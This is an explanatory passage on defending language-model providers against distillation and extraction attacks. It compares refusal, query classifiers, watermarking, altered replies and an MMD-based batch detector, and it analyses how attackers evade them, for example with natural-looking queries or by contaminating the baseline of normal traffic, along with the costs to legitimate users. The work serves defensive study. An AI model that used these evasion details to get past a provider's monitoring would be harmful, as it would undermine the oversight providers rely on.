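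Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), support the companies' account in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They name six Chinese companies and say that the campaigns also targeted the GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The advisory is useful because the agencies can draw on evidence from more than one provider, but like the companies, they are not neutral in this dispute. It also contains at least one error, since it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025.

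### When the provider withholds its answers

Suppose a provider detects a share r of an attacker's queries and refuses to answer them. To get n answers, the attacker then needs on average

$$\frac{n}{1-r}$$

queries. If the provider catches half the queries, the attacker needs twice as many, and if it catches 99%, the attacker needs 100 times as many. Monitoring therefore favours whichever kind of query the provider is less likely to catch. It can also remove the usual remedy for poor queries, which is to send more of them.

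Krishna and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish real inputs from the queries used in their attacks on language tasks. The classifiers were about 99% accurate on both random words and Wikipedia-based queries. This defence would make both attacks far more expensive without changing which one works better. The Wikipedia-based queries were probably easy to recognise because they contained jumbled questions and swapped words. Fluent questions from a modern language model would be a harder test for the classifiers.

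The two kinds of query differ more when the target can reject queries. In Krishna and colleagues' work, such a target rejected 97.2% of random queries but only 78.6% of Wikipedia-based ones, so Wikipedia text produced nearly eight times as many usable answers per query.

Krishna and colleagues also tested watermarking, in which the service deliberately gives a few wrong answers and records them. If a copy later gives the same wrong answers, the owner has evidence of theft. They found that the classifiers and the watermarks worked against naive attackers but failed against attackers who adapted to them.

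Ye and colleagues tested defences against their own attack, which uses generated images and text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified about half of the synthetic data, which would roughly double the attacker's costs if the provider refused every flagged query. But flagging half of all inputs at random would also catch about half of the synthetic ones, so the figure means little without the share of real inputs that GPT-4o flagged.

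Adding noise to the target's outputs lowered the accuracy of Ye and colleagues' surrogates by roughly 7 to 8 points. If all five of their main surrogates lost 8 points, generated queries would still beat random queries sent to an undefended target on four tasks and roughly tie on SkinCancer. The noise would presumably hurt attacks with random queries too. Because the extraction attack uses only hard labels, noise can affect it only by changing some of the labels or by disturbing the selection of images. Changing labels would also change the answers that ordinary customers receive.

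Providers of language models can alter their replies more selectively. Google mentions real-time defences that can make a copied model worse, and the US agencies recommend subtly changing the replies sent to suspected attackers. This can be worse for the attacker than a refusal, because the surrogate may learn from the altered replies.

### Comparing batches with normal traffic

Individual queries in an attack often look harmless, so a provider may learn more by examining many at once. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) describes a method for doing this. The method turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with batches of past queries that the provider believes to be normal.

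The comparison uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k(x, y) be the similarity of two queries, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. For a normal batch X and an incoming batch Y,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs of different queries. If both batches contain the same kinds of query, two queries from different batches are on average as similar as two from the same batch, so the result is about zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each batch but only 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2.

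The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of normal batches and choosing a value that only 5% of the pairs exceed. It needs no examples of attacks. It scores each incoming batch by averaging 20 comparisons with normal batches, which reduces random variation and keeps false alarms well below 5%.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal queries. Eight used the random or Wikipedia-based queries from Krishna's team, and four used MeaeQ's on-topic Wikipedia sentences. One used SQuAD questions wrapped in a fixed template, and one used medical questions that the attack generated. The normal queries usually came from the target's own task, such as real film reviews for a film-review classifier.

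The detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches, or about six out of 2,100. It caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries, 93.7% of batches with 10% attack queries, and 59.0% of batches with 5%.

This drop occurs because the expected score scales with the square of the attack queries' share of the batch. If that share is ρ and the squared MMD between pure attack traffic and normal traffic is D, the expected score is ρ²D. At a 5% share, the expected score is a quarter of its value at 10% and 1/400 of its value for a pure attack. Larger batches improve detection by reducing random variation. In a test on five of the pairings at the 5% share, detection rose from 1.2% with batches of 100 queries to 74.4% with batches of 1,500.

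The results for Krishna's queries come closest to showing how monitoring affects random and natural queries differently. The table gives the share of batches that the detector caught:

| Task | Random words, 5% of batch | Wikipedia text, 5% of batch | Random words, 10% of batch | Wikipedia text, 10% of batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 88.0% | 52.7% | 100% | 100% |
| MNLI | 65.3% | 11.3% | 100% | 100% |
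| SQuAD | 86.0% | 4.0% | 100% | 60.7% |
| BoolQ | 90.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 51.3% |

Random words stood out much more than Wikipedia text when attack queries made up a small part of the traffic. When they made up 25% or more, the detector caught every batch of either kind. This kind of monitoring can therefore increase the advantage of natural text, but only when attack queries are rare.

Generated queries may not have the same advantage as Wikipedia text. At a 5% share, the detector caught 46.7% of the batches containing generated medical questions, though the rate varied widely between runs. It caught 100% of the batches containing SQuAD questions in a fixed template, a higher rate than for random words on any task. Natural content evidently does not prevent a repeated pattern from being detected, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of highly repetitive prompts.

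Liu and colleagues also tested versions of MeaeQ designed to resemble normal traffic more closely. At a 5% share, these versions reduced detection from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but they also reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%.

The detector fails if the provider's record of normal traffic already contains many attack queries. If attack queries make up a share c of that record, the expected score becomes (ρ − c)²D. When c and ρ are both 5%, the expected score is zero, while an entirely normal batch looks abnormal. Liu and colleagues' measurements match this prediction closely. With 5% contamination, the detector caught only 0.3% of the batches with a 5% attack share and raised false alarms on 62.7% of normal batches.

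A detector that works reliably on one kind of data may also fail on another. PRADA, an earlier detector based on distances between queries, caught every attack on image classifiers in its own tests, with no false alarms. When Liu and colleagues applied its original method to text, it flagged 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers, so it could not tell the two groups apart.

The February attacks on Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account, less than half of the detector's batch size, so a provider would have to combine traffic from several accounts to fill a batch. Unless the provider already knew which accounts belonged together, traffic from unrelated customers would dilute the signal. This may be why Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

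### Costs to legitimate users

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* that every common distillation method also has harmless uses. For example, a student may ask for step-by-step reasoning, and a researcher may ask a model to grade other models' answers.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier mostly flags legitimate queries. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 queries belong to an attack, and a classifier correctly labels 99% of the attack queries and 99% of the legitimate ones. It will catch 99 attack queries and wrongly flag 999 legitimate ones, so about ten of every eleven flagged queries will be legitimate. If the provider refuses every flagged query, it will reject 1% of legitimate queries.

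The batch detector's much lower false-alarm rate of 0.3% applies only to customers who resemble earlier customers, because Liu and colleagues drew their normal test batches from the same datasets as the batches that set the threshold. The detector measures whether traffic is unusual, not whether anyone intends to copy the model. If a hospital's clinical notes or a software tester's random strings make up 10% of a batch and differ from past traffic as much as the attack queries did, the detector will be about as likely to flag that batch as one containing an attack. Speakers of languages that are rare in past traffic could face the same problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover all languages or subjects, and they recommend human review and a way to appeal.

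The harm a false alarm does depends partly on how the provider responds. Anthropic sometimes asks suspicious accounts to verify their identity, which is a nuisance but gives innocent customers a way to regain access. A customer who is refused at least knows that something went wrong. Subtly altered replies are riskier, because an innocent customer may rely on them without knowing that the provider changed them.
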